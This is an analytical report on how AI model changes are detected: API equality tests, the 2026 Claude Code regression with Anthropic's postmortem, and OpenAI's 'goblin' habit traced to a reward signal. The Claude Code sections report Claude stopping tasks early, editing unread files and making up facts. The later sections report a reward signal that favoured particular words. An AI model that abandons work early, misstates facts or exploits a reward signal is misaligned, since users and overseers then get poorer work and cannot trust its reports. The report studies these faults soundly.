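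Even a perfect tracker of this kind would measure only whether code passes automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared those tests with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. The maintainers would have accepted only 68 per cent of the benchmark's reference solutions, all of which pass the tests. A change that made Claude's code untidy or hard to maintain could therefore annoy many users without changing the pass rate.

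### Testing whether an API serves the same model

A tester needs far fewer samples to find out whether a model has changed than to find out whether it has got worse. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how to detect a change without grading any answers. The tester sends the same prompts to two systems several times and checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source. For an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, the tester can run the published weights as the reference. The weights of GPT and Claude are not public, so the reference has to be replies the tester saved earlier from the same API.

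Their most effective method compares replies position by position. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token, and the test statistic is

average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, replies should match across the sets about as often as within them, and the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies at 14, and a reference reply and an API reply at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. To judge whether 8 is unusually large, the tester can mix all the replies, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give 8 or more, the systems probably differ.

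Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as quantization and watermarking (subtly biasing word choice so that software can later recognize the text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. Additional training was easier to detect. After a model had been trained on 1,000 examples of code in a single pass, the test had a better than even chance of detecting a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A provider that retrains a model for one purpose may therefore change its behaviour on other tasks.

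In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each one Llama model at one provider. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One prompt asked for the continuation of a passage about a book. All three published samples from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year, while the reference samples varied. Each reply looks normal by itself, so a user could have noticed the lack of variety only by asking repeatedly.

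Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and states that nobody had shared the work with Together before publication. The prompts and code are public, so others can check the result.

A failed test does not necessarily mean that a model has become less useful. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the statistical difference and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). Passing one test is also not enough to show that an endpoint is faithful to the original model, since Amazon's version of the smallest Llama 3 model passed on Wikipedia text and programming but failed on general instructions.

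*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper method for APIs that reveal the probability the model gave to a token. If a token's probability falls from 90 to 88 per cent, a tester who can only count sampled replies needs about 3,800 from each date for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A tester who can read the probability directly needs only a handful of single-token requests, provided the change is larger than the small variations caused by server load.

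The method was cheap enough to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15 per cent of those checked. The researchers had no list of real changes to compare against, so they flagged a shift only if it was large both in absolute terms and relative to that endpoint's usual variation. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, although Nebius AI added that it made changes regularly. The result makes it credible that providers often change models without announcing it. It doesn't show how many of the 37 changes a user would have noticed, since a harmless update to the serving software can also shift a probability.

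Some customers worry that they are not getting the advertised model at all. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It applied model equality testing to three of them, using eight model configurations and four benchmarks. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. A second method, which identifies a model from its typical answers, gave broadly similar results. This second check matters because up to 32 comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce one or two false alarms even if every service supplied the advertised model. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts that the researchers tried.

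These methods would have been of limited use to the people who complained about Codex and Claude Code, because they all test an API, and both Anthropic's January fault and the Codex fault that johnzfitch found were in the harness. Someone could apply the same statistics to an assistant's complete output, but would have to save a reference set of that output before anything went wrong.

### How often medical anecdotes prove right

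One commenter in the discussion that Frontpage preserves proposed a public reporting system for coding assistants, modelled on MedWatch, the American system for reporting suspected drug side effects. Doctors have long had to decide how far to trust such reports, and some researchers have checked how many old ones proved correct.

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) followed up first reports that major medical journals published in 1963. He judged 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports (74 per cent) to be clearly correct. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) followed up 63 suspected reactions reported in journals in 1997. They found that 52 had received no further detailed evaluation and that controlled studies supported only three.

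The share of anecdotes counted as correct can therefore be 74 per cent or 5 per cent, depending partly on how much proof researchers require and how they count reports that nobody followed up. Many of the 52 reactions may have been real.

Neither figure applies to viral posts about chatbots. A doctor who publishes a case normally names the drug and describes when the symptoms appeared, and an editor has chosen the report from many others. johnzfitch's bug report was comparably detailed, but most screenshots are not. To calculate fairly how often chatbot users are right, someone would have to list every complaint from a given period before knowing how any of them turned out, then investigate them all, including those the company never answered.

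## February to April 2026: Claude Code and its users' own logs

Claude Code keeps a record of each session on the user's own computer. In April 2026 one heavy user published an analysis of two months of these records, which seemed to show that Claude had started editing files without reading them and giving up on tasks early. Three weeks later Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse and named three causes, all in the harness. But the earliest cause dates from March 4, and most of the decline in the logs came before that, in February.

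### The complaint from AMD

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chip company AMD's AI group, filed the complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on April 2, according to VentureBeat. She wrote that Claude had regressed so far that it could not be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that the GitHub account, StellarAccident, was traced to her through one of her LinkedIn posts. The analysis covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (steps such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 thinking blocks (passages where the model reasons before acting).

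Ben Vanik did most of the analysis that press reports credited to Laurenzo. He supplied the logs and built the tools, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text, and Laurenzo filed the issue. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's blog post, credits the filing to Laurenzo and the data analysis to Vanik. On Hacker News, a user called noxa wrote "I'm the author of the report in there" and linked to a script on the GitHub account benvanik, so noxa is almost certainly Vanik. The same account published the full text, benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from the account owner's data.

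The logs cover one person's work on four software projects. According to TechRadar, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the analysis contains no data from them.

### What the logs recorded

The most useful measure is the average number of files Claude read for each edit, which fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. Between the same two periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. Such edits are risky because the model lacks the surrounding context. benvanik describes Claude inserting new code between a function and the comment that explained it.

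These counts are better evidence than a user's impressions. As late as April 16, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) relayed the theory that the complaints came from habituation. Habituation could explain why Vanik interrupted Claude about six times as often per tool call in March as in early February, but it could not change how many files Claude opened before an edit.

A change in the kind of work could lower the number of reads per edit, however. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then scaled up to five to ten or more, across ten projects. If difficult work needed 8 reads per edit and routine work needed 1.5, a fall in difficult work from 80 to 10 per cent of edits would lower the average from 6.7 to about 2.2 without any change in Claude. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it can't be ruled out from the logs because they have no control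 group, such as the same tasks run on an older version of Claude Code.

The baseline is also small. The 72 edits to unread files in the early period were 6.2 per cent of all edits in that period, which implies about 1,160 edits and roughly 16,000 tool calls, or 7 per cent of the data. Vanik had no detailed January logs to add because, he wrote, Claude had deleted them. He also wrote that Claude Code deletes logs after 20 days unless the user changes a setting, so few other users could repeat the analysis.

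The second measure came from a script that checked Claude's last message whenever Claude was about to stop work. If the message contained any of more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" or "good stopping point", the script made Claude carry on. This happened 173 times between March 8 and 25, about ten times a day, and never before March 8.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and the script could not catch anything before he installed it, on a date the report does not give. The script could also flag accurate statements. "Existing bug" was on the list, so Claude would trigger the script by truthfully reporting a bug that someone else had introduced. The report's totals are also inconsistent, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

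Thinking length was harder to measure, because between March 5 and 12 Claude Code gradually stopped saving the text of Claude's thinking in the logs. Each thinking block still carried a signature, a string that was longer when the thinking was longer. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the correlation between their lengths was 0.971, so Vanik's analysis used the signatures to estimate the length of the missing text. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after March 12.

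The later estimates assume that the relation between signature and text stayed the same after the text disappeared. But the 67 per cent drop by late February happened while the text was still visible, so missing text cannot have caused it.

Some of the report's most striking figures are much weaker. Vanik's use of the word "simplest" in his own prompts rose by 642 per cent, but the report's rates imply only 4 uses before March 8 and 19 after. The report also gives an 80-fold increase in requests to Anthropic's API, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request, so the February count must be incomplete.

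### Cherny's two replies

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on GitHub and repeated his reply on Hacker News as bcherny. A dated copy of that discussion, *Issue*, places it on Monday, April 6. He thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but rejected the central suspicion that Anthropic had cut Claude's thinking and hidden the evidence. He wrote that the new setting hid thinking from the interface to save time and did not affect the thinking itself. He suggested that someone analyzing saved logs could mistake hidden thinking for absent thinking.

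This was a fair warning about the logs after March 5, but it didn't explain the drop in February or the counts of reads and edits, which didn't depend on seeing Claude's thoughts. For February and early March, Cherny pointed to two real changes. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how long to think at each turn instead of working within a fixed budget. On March 3, it lowered the default reasoning effort to medium.

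Cherny explained how users could reverse both changes in their settings. But noxa wrote in the same discussion that he had already set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If he had done so from the start, neither change could explain his results. He did not say when he changed the settings, and he may have done so only after he noticed the trouble.

Cherny also asked users who still had problems at high effort to send him their sessions. A user called JamesSwift posted several session identifiers, and about five hours after his first reply, Cherny reported that he had read five transcripts. All of them had used high effort, so the lower default did not explain the problems. Adaptive thinking seemed to have assigned too little reasoning to some turns. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made up facts, such as an API version number, while the turns with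 deep reasoning were correct.

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from five sessions chosen by a dissatisfied user. To show that missing reasoning caused the errors, Cherny would also have needed to count the turns in which Claude did not reason and was still right. He recommended turning off adaptive thinking while the company investigated. One user wrote that this made a huge difference, but JamesSwift tried it and soon posted more bad sessions.

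Cherny's second reply appeared only on Hacker News. Anthropic left the GitHub issue closed, which angered users who thought he had just conceded their point.

### The three causes in the postmortem

On April 23 Anthropic announced that it had traced the reports to three changes in Claude Code. The changes also affected two related products, its Agent SDK and Cowork.

| Change | Active, by Anthropic's account | Models affected |
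|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic chose to lower the effort from high to medium because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's evaluations had shown that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much faster replies on most tasks.

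A small average decline can be a large decline for some users. Suppose 90 per cent of tasks are easy enough that medium effort makes no difference, and on the other 10 per cent the success rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The overall rate drops by only 2 percentage points, but someone who does only hard tasks succeeds a third less often. People like Vanik, who had Claude write graphics drivers, were probably in that position.

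Anthropic listed the new default in the changelog and announced it in a window inside Claude Code. Many people still missed it, including a Hacker News user who lost about a day's work before finding out. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

The default may not have gone up for everyone on April 7. According to VentureBeat, that day's changelog listed the increase for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid for API access or used Claude through cloud platforms. It didn't list individual subscribers, who may have stayed on medium longer. By the time of the postmortem, every user's default was high or above.

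Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. It added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

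InfoQ (2026) describes this as a 3 per cent drop in quality, which overstates what a single evaluation can show. Anthropic did not publish the number of runs, and reliably detecting a fall of 3 points can take thousands. Testing enough prompt lines on enough evaluations will also produce a bad result by chance. But both models lost about the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The drop also has a plausible mechanism, because a model limited to 25 words between steps has less room to note what it has found and what it plans to do.

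Users could hardly have identified this fault themselves, because anyone disappointed by Opus 4.7 in its first four days was trying a new model and a new instruction at the same time.

### Lost reasoning and faster-draining limits

The March 26 bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache text they have already processed, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long enough pause, the servers delete the cached text and must process the conversation again. To leave less text to process, Anthropic decided that Claude Code would drop the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, then go back to keeping everything.

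The bug removed all but the most recent block of Claude's reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was mid-step, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools.

The same bug could use up a subscriber's allowance. A cache helps only if the start of the new request matches the stored text, and removing old reasoning breaks the match. At the API prices in Vanik's report, reading 200,000 tokens from the cache costs $0.30, while processing and storing them again costs $3.75. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but their usage counts against limits. Anthropic wrote that it believed these cache misses had caused the separate complaints that limits were running out too fast.

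They were probably not the only cause. Also on March 26, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. It expected about 7 per cent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Another GitHub user, seanGSISG, had found in records of nearly 120,000 API calls that in early March Claude Code had switched from a one-hour cache to a five-minute one. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had deliberately made a change on March 6 but denied that it raised costs overall.

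After the postmortem, *Thinking Depth Regression* withdrew its claim that the shorter cache was a deliberate cost measure and attributed the cache misses to the bug. But the bug began 20 days after the switch to the shorter cache, so it cannot have caused the cache misses from early March.

Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because of two unrelated experiments. One, which ran only internally, changed how servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those staff used to test the public version. This suggests that most command-line users never had the bug, although Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions affected.

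The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. A Hacker News commenter, rfc_1149, suggested that a natural test would check that Claude Code cleared old reasoning after an idle hour, which it did, but that nobody had thought to check whether it kept the reasoning on later turns. An ordinary benchmark would also miss the bug, since it runs each task from start to finish without an hour's break.

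Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but users disagreed in the Hacker News discussion of its postmortem. One described planning a task with Claude, leaving it to work, and often returning more than an hour later. The bug could affect nearly every long session for someone who worked this way, while a colleague who finished each session in one sitting would never see it.

### The users' claims against the postmortem

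Anthropic confirmed Claude Code had got worse, but users had claimed much more. In the table, "denied" means Anthropic rejected a claim, not that anyone outside the company has disproved it.

| Users' claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse | Confirmed | Anthropic named three causes |
| The decline began in early March | Confirmed | Lower default effort from March 4 |
| The decline began in February | Open | Vanik's logs, and adaptive thinking from February 9 |
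| Adaptive thinking skipped reasoning that Claude needed | Open | Cherny's five transcripts |
| Usage limits ran out faster | Confirmed | The idle-hour bug and the announced peak-hour limits |
| Anthropic hid Claude's thinking to conceal a cut | Denied | Anthropic confirmed only a change of display |
| Claude also got worse in other companies' software | Denied | Anthropic found the API unaffected |
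| Anthropic reduced thinking when its servers were busy | Denied | Vanik's logs offer little support |

The February start is the most interesting of the open claims, because the log analysis gives weekly figures to set beside Anthropic's dates.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 (from January 30) | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking |
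| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Idle-hour bug |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before March 4, so nothing in the postmortem can explain it. The timing fits adaptive thinking better, since the ratio nearly halved in the week after its introduction. But Opus 4.6 arrived at about the same time, so part of that drop may reflect the change of model. The ratio had also fallen much more, from 21.8 to 6.3, before adaptive thinking was introduced, so other factors could move it a lot. However, the 21.8 figure covers at most three days, from January 30 to February 1.

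The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, although Cherny had told users that the company was investigating it. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the idle-hour bug may have caused what Cherny saw, because a session that keeps losing its reasoning looks much like one that never reasoned. That's possible, but Cherny had access to Anthropic's records of the sessions and described turns in which the model had produced no reasoning. Anthropic may also have investigated adaptive thinking and found nothing wrong.

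Other complaints have no matching cause either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" over the previous two weeks even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default would not have affected him, though the bug might have. Several people on Hacker News had noticed a decline while using Claude through other software, such as GitHub's Copilot. If Anthropic was right that the API was unaffected, changes to Claude Code's harness cannot explain what they saw, but habituation or chance might. One commenter gave Claude the same written description of an app several times, with the same settings, and got plans that ranged from beautiful to useless.

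Some of the most widely shared evidence was flawed. On April 12 the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark posted that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent accuracy, which they took as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first result came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the 6 tasks common to both runs, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent, mostly because of one made-up answer. The users who shared the post were right that Claude Code had problems that month, but this comparison didn't show it.

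### Was Claude throttled at busy times?

The most serious accusation was that Anthropic made Claude think less when its servers were busy. noxa stated this as fact, writing that the company had made thinking "variable by load" and had run Claude at about a tenth of its former thinking depth for a month. In his own report, he estimated that depth had fallen to about a quarter of its former level.

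The report also tests by time of day whether load was the cause, and the results mostly go against that idea. If load were the cause, Claude should have thought more outside working hours. After March 8, the estimated median length of its thinking was 589 characters during working hours on the American west coast and 485 in the evening and at night.

The report argues instead that the length of Claude's thinking had become much more variable from hour to hour. Thinking was 8.8 times as long in the best hour as in the worst, compared with 2.6 times before. But the best hour, 1 a.m., contains only 13 thinking blocks, and the next best contains 50. Without those two hours the ratio is 2.6, the same as in the earlier period. Vanik may also have given Claude different work at different hours, which would affect the length of its thinking regardless of load.

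noxa believed that subscribers got worse service than API users. Another commenter asked him whether he had run the same prompts through a subscription and through the API and compared the amount of thinking. That comparison would have tested his claim fairly well, but neither he nor anyone else in the discussion posted one.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote on April 11 that Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve demand better. Anthropic did tell Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). It had openly limited use at those hours, but that does not necessarily mean it also made the product worse.

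Users had better grounds for a milder version of the accusation. Every change in the postmortem was meant to make Claude Code faster or cheaper to run: the lower effort setting reduced thinking, the idle-hour change reduced the text to be processed, and the length limit reduced the text Claude wrote. Efficiency measures had also led to some of Claude's faults in August and September 2025. Anthropic said it lowered the effort setting because replies were slow and users complained about token use. Both reasons may be true, but Anthropic may also have wanted to save computing power, which only its internal records could confirm.

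### The anger at earlier denials

The postmortem did not calm everyone. Willison concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the harness, not the models, was at fault. Many users already knew that something was wrong and were angry that they had been told otherwise. Nolan reports that Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting anyone who raises concerns". Others noted that Anthropic had published its admission on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

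Some of Anthropic's early statements were true. Cherny answered "This is false" to the claim that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code, but he also acknowledged the lower default effort, which Anthropic had announced. However, his first reply on April 6 attributed the complaints to settings and a display change, when the idle-hour bug had been active for 11 days. *Thinking Depth Regression* quotes his comment from April 12 or 13 that the company had ruled out "harness regressions" as a cause of the complaints about usage limits. Ten days later, the postmortem blamed those complaints on a harness bug that Anthropic had fixed on April 10. Anthropic may not yet have connected the bug to the complaints when Cherny commented, but his denial would have looked much like a cover-up to a user whose allowance had vanished.

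Anthropic wrote that it had begun investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It credited the discovery of the faults to users who had sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples. On April 23 it reset every subscriber's usage limits. This did little for subscribers who had already cancelled or whose weekly allowance was about to renew.

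The company also promised that more of its staff would use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers have. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and engineers would keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Any change that might make Claude less capable would reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

Anthropic also planned to improve its automated code reviewer. When engineers reran the reviewer on the faulty code, along with the related code it needed for context, it found the idle-hour bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about. Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer flags sound code as faulty.

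data-ottawa, who had complained about Claude the previous summer, asked why the checks that Anthropic promised in September 2025 had not caught the new faults. Anthropic has not answered publicly, but the earlier faults were in the servers, and the company had promised to test the systems that served the model. In spring 2026 those systems were, by its account, working normally. A test that sent questions straight to them would have bypassed the harness, where all three problems were.

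Better testing would not have stopped Anthropic from lowering the default effort, because the company had already measured the resulting loss and thought users would accept it.

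## April to December 2026: repeated words and later complaints

On April 29, 2026, six days after Anthropic published its postmortem on Claude Code, OpenAI confirmed users' complaints that its GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated conversations. A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make a reply wrong, and some users enjoyed the mentions. But a computer can count the words, so this complaint was far easier to check than the claims that GPT-4 or Claude had become less intelligent.

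### How the habit became public

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find these increases especially alarming.

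The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 complained that ChatGPT now used "goblin" in almost every conversation. In one recent chat, it had used the word three times in four messages, including in the phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". pants2 linked to Reddit threads with the same complaint and asked readers to search their own chat histories for the word. This was better than the requests in most viral posts, because saved chats are dated and don't depend on memory.

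OpenAI's attempt to suppress the habit brought the story to a much wider audience in late April. The company had posted the instructions for Codex on GitHub, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported, and people found a strange line in them shortly after the release of GPT-5.5. The line, which Willison (2026) quoted on April 28, told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post from the same day by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot.

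That guess was reasonable, but the line did not prove it. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from that week, noted that engineers have long called mysterious faults "gremlins" and suggested instead that a tester might have seen the model use the word normally and mistaken it for a fixation.

Better evidence came within days. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, Nik Pash, who works on Codex, wrote that the model's tendency to mention goblins was one of the reasons for the ban. Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, plotted how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's conclusion, "It's true." Arena also noted that it had not instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning gremlins. Its count was independent, so the complaint had confirmation from outside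 OpenAI as well as from within.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* credits the discovery to people who used GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool that lets a model operate a computer. Their posts were funny and spread widely, but GPT-5.4 users had reported the same behavior before GPT-5.5 was released.

### Counting a word before and after a release

A change in how often a model uses a word is easier to check than a decline in its intelligence. A program can count the word in stored replies from before and after a release, and two people who search the same text for it will get the same number. A tester who wants to show that a model has become less intelligent needs tasks, a way of marking the answers and some reason to think that the marks reflect intelligence. The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023 was largely about the marking.

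A rise of 175 per cent means that the new rate is 2.75 times the old one. The text of OpenAI's account gives only relative rises, so the table uses three invented starting rates. It assumes that no reply uses the word more than once.

| Old rate | New rate | Extra uses per million replies | Chance of meeting the word in 500 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.75 in 1,000 | 1,750 | 39%, rising to 75% |
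| 1 in 10,000 | 2.75 in 10,000 | 175 | 5%, rising to 13% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.75 in 1 million | 1.75 | 0.05%, rising to 0.14% |

Many regular users would notice the change in the first row, but practically nobody would notice the one in the last row, even though a headline saying that mentions of goblins had nearly tripled would be accurate.

To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of this size, a tester needs enough text to expect about 10 uses of the word from the old version and 26 from the new one. For a rare word that the old version used in 1 in 10,000 replies, that means roughly 96,000 replies from each version. A computer can search that many replies for a word very quickly, whereas grading them for quality would be a huge job. The main difficulty for outsiders is getting the replies, since OpenAI and Arena had them but an ordinary user has only their own.

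Counts can also be misleading. If a new version writes replies that are 30 per cent longer, most words will appear more often per reply, so it is safer to count uses per million words. A word may also suit the topic. When OpenAI looked for other overused creatures, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. After the Codex instruction went viral, many people presumably typed "goblin" into ChatGPT to see what would happen, so a count from that week should leave out conversations in which the user mentioned the word first.

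Anyone who compares the frequency of every word in the language will always find a few that became more common by chance. The goblin count largely avoids this problem because the safety researcher proposed the words before anyone counted them, and the rise continued in a later model. But anecdotes are also biased towards funny words. One person who replied to pants2 remembered ChatGPT overusing "verdant", which is much easier to overlook than "goblin".

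### Tests that failed to find any goblins

For *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blogger with the GitHub account dylanbowman314 spent about an hour trying to reproduce the habit and mostly failed. Asked ten times through the API for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", it never chose "goblin", whereas the older GPT-5.2 chose it eight times. GPT-5.5 also did not mention a goblin in any of ten conversations about fantasy and adventure.

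The blogger took this as evidence against the theory that training had caused the habit, but OpenAI soon confirmed that theory. Users had complained about goblins in metaphors, especially for software faults and other hidden problems. The tests were careful, covering every model several times with and without the Codex instructions, but they asked for a one-word answer, which leaves no room for a metaphor. Goblins became rarer between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the favourite-word test, while Arena and OpenAI found that they became more common in real conversations.

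Ten tries are also too few to rule out a habit that appears in only a few per cent of replies. A fairer test would have been to give each model a few hundred ordinary requests to explain or debug something, then search the answers for the habit.

Context probably mattered too. One commenter asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, got a reply with a goblin in it, and told the model they liked it. After that, goblins appeared in every other turn.

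### The Nerdy personality

One of the personalities that ChatGPT's users could choose was called Nerdy. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". When OpenAI investigated again after the release of GPT-5.4, it found that Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The rate per reply was therefore about 78 times as high as in all the other replies together:

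(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by personality. Mentions rose by 3,881 per cent with Nerdy, 737 per cent with Quirky, 265 per cent with Friendly and 64 per cent with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional.

The next table shows how different these percentages look as counts in a million replies from each model. It assumes that Nerdy's share of replies stayed the same and that mentions in all other replies rose by 64 per cent, as they did for the default. The starting number for the other personalities, 98, is invented, and the remaining counts are calculated from it.

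| Personality | Replies | Mentions with GPT-5.2 | Mentions with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 8 | 320 |
| All others | 975,000 | 98 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 106 | 480 |

Total mentions rise about four and a half times, and more than 80 per cent of the increase comes from the Nerdy personality, which produced one reply in forty. A user of the default personality might well have searched their history and found nothing, but that wouldn't have meant a Nerdy user was exaggerating. The user pants2 didn't say which personality was switched on.

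The concentration in Nerdy also helped OpenAI reject the explanation that the models had picked up a trend from the internet, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly. But a playful system prompt would produce some extra mentions of goblins by itself, so the company still had to find out why they had become so much more common.

### The reward signal and how the habit spread

The repeated words came from a reward signal, as GPT-4o's flattery had in April 2025. Staff used Codex to compare replies the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to replies containing those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

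A signal with no such tendency would favour the creatures in about half of the datasets. OpenAI's text does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2 per cent requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If there were 21 independent datasets, a neutral signal would favour the creatures in 16 or more only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less certain that the signal rewarded the word itself. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by changing only "goblin" to "problem" in the replies and rescoring them, but it reports no such test. Either way, the model would have learned to use the word more often.

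OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. The company says this happened because it reused some of the model's replies as examples for later fine-tuning. Suppose the reward raises the share of Nerdy replies that mention a goblin from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and these Nerdy replies make up a tenth of the examples in the next round. If the rate in the other examples is still 1 in 1,000, the overall rate is 1.9 in 1,000. A model that imitates this mixture will mention goblins nearly twice as often as before, even for people who never chose Nerdy. If some of its new replies also become examples, the rate can rise again.

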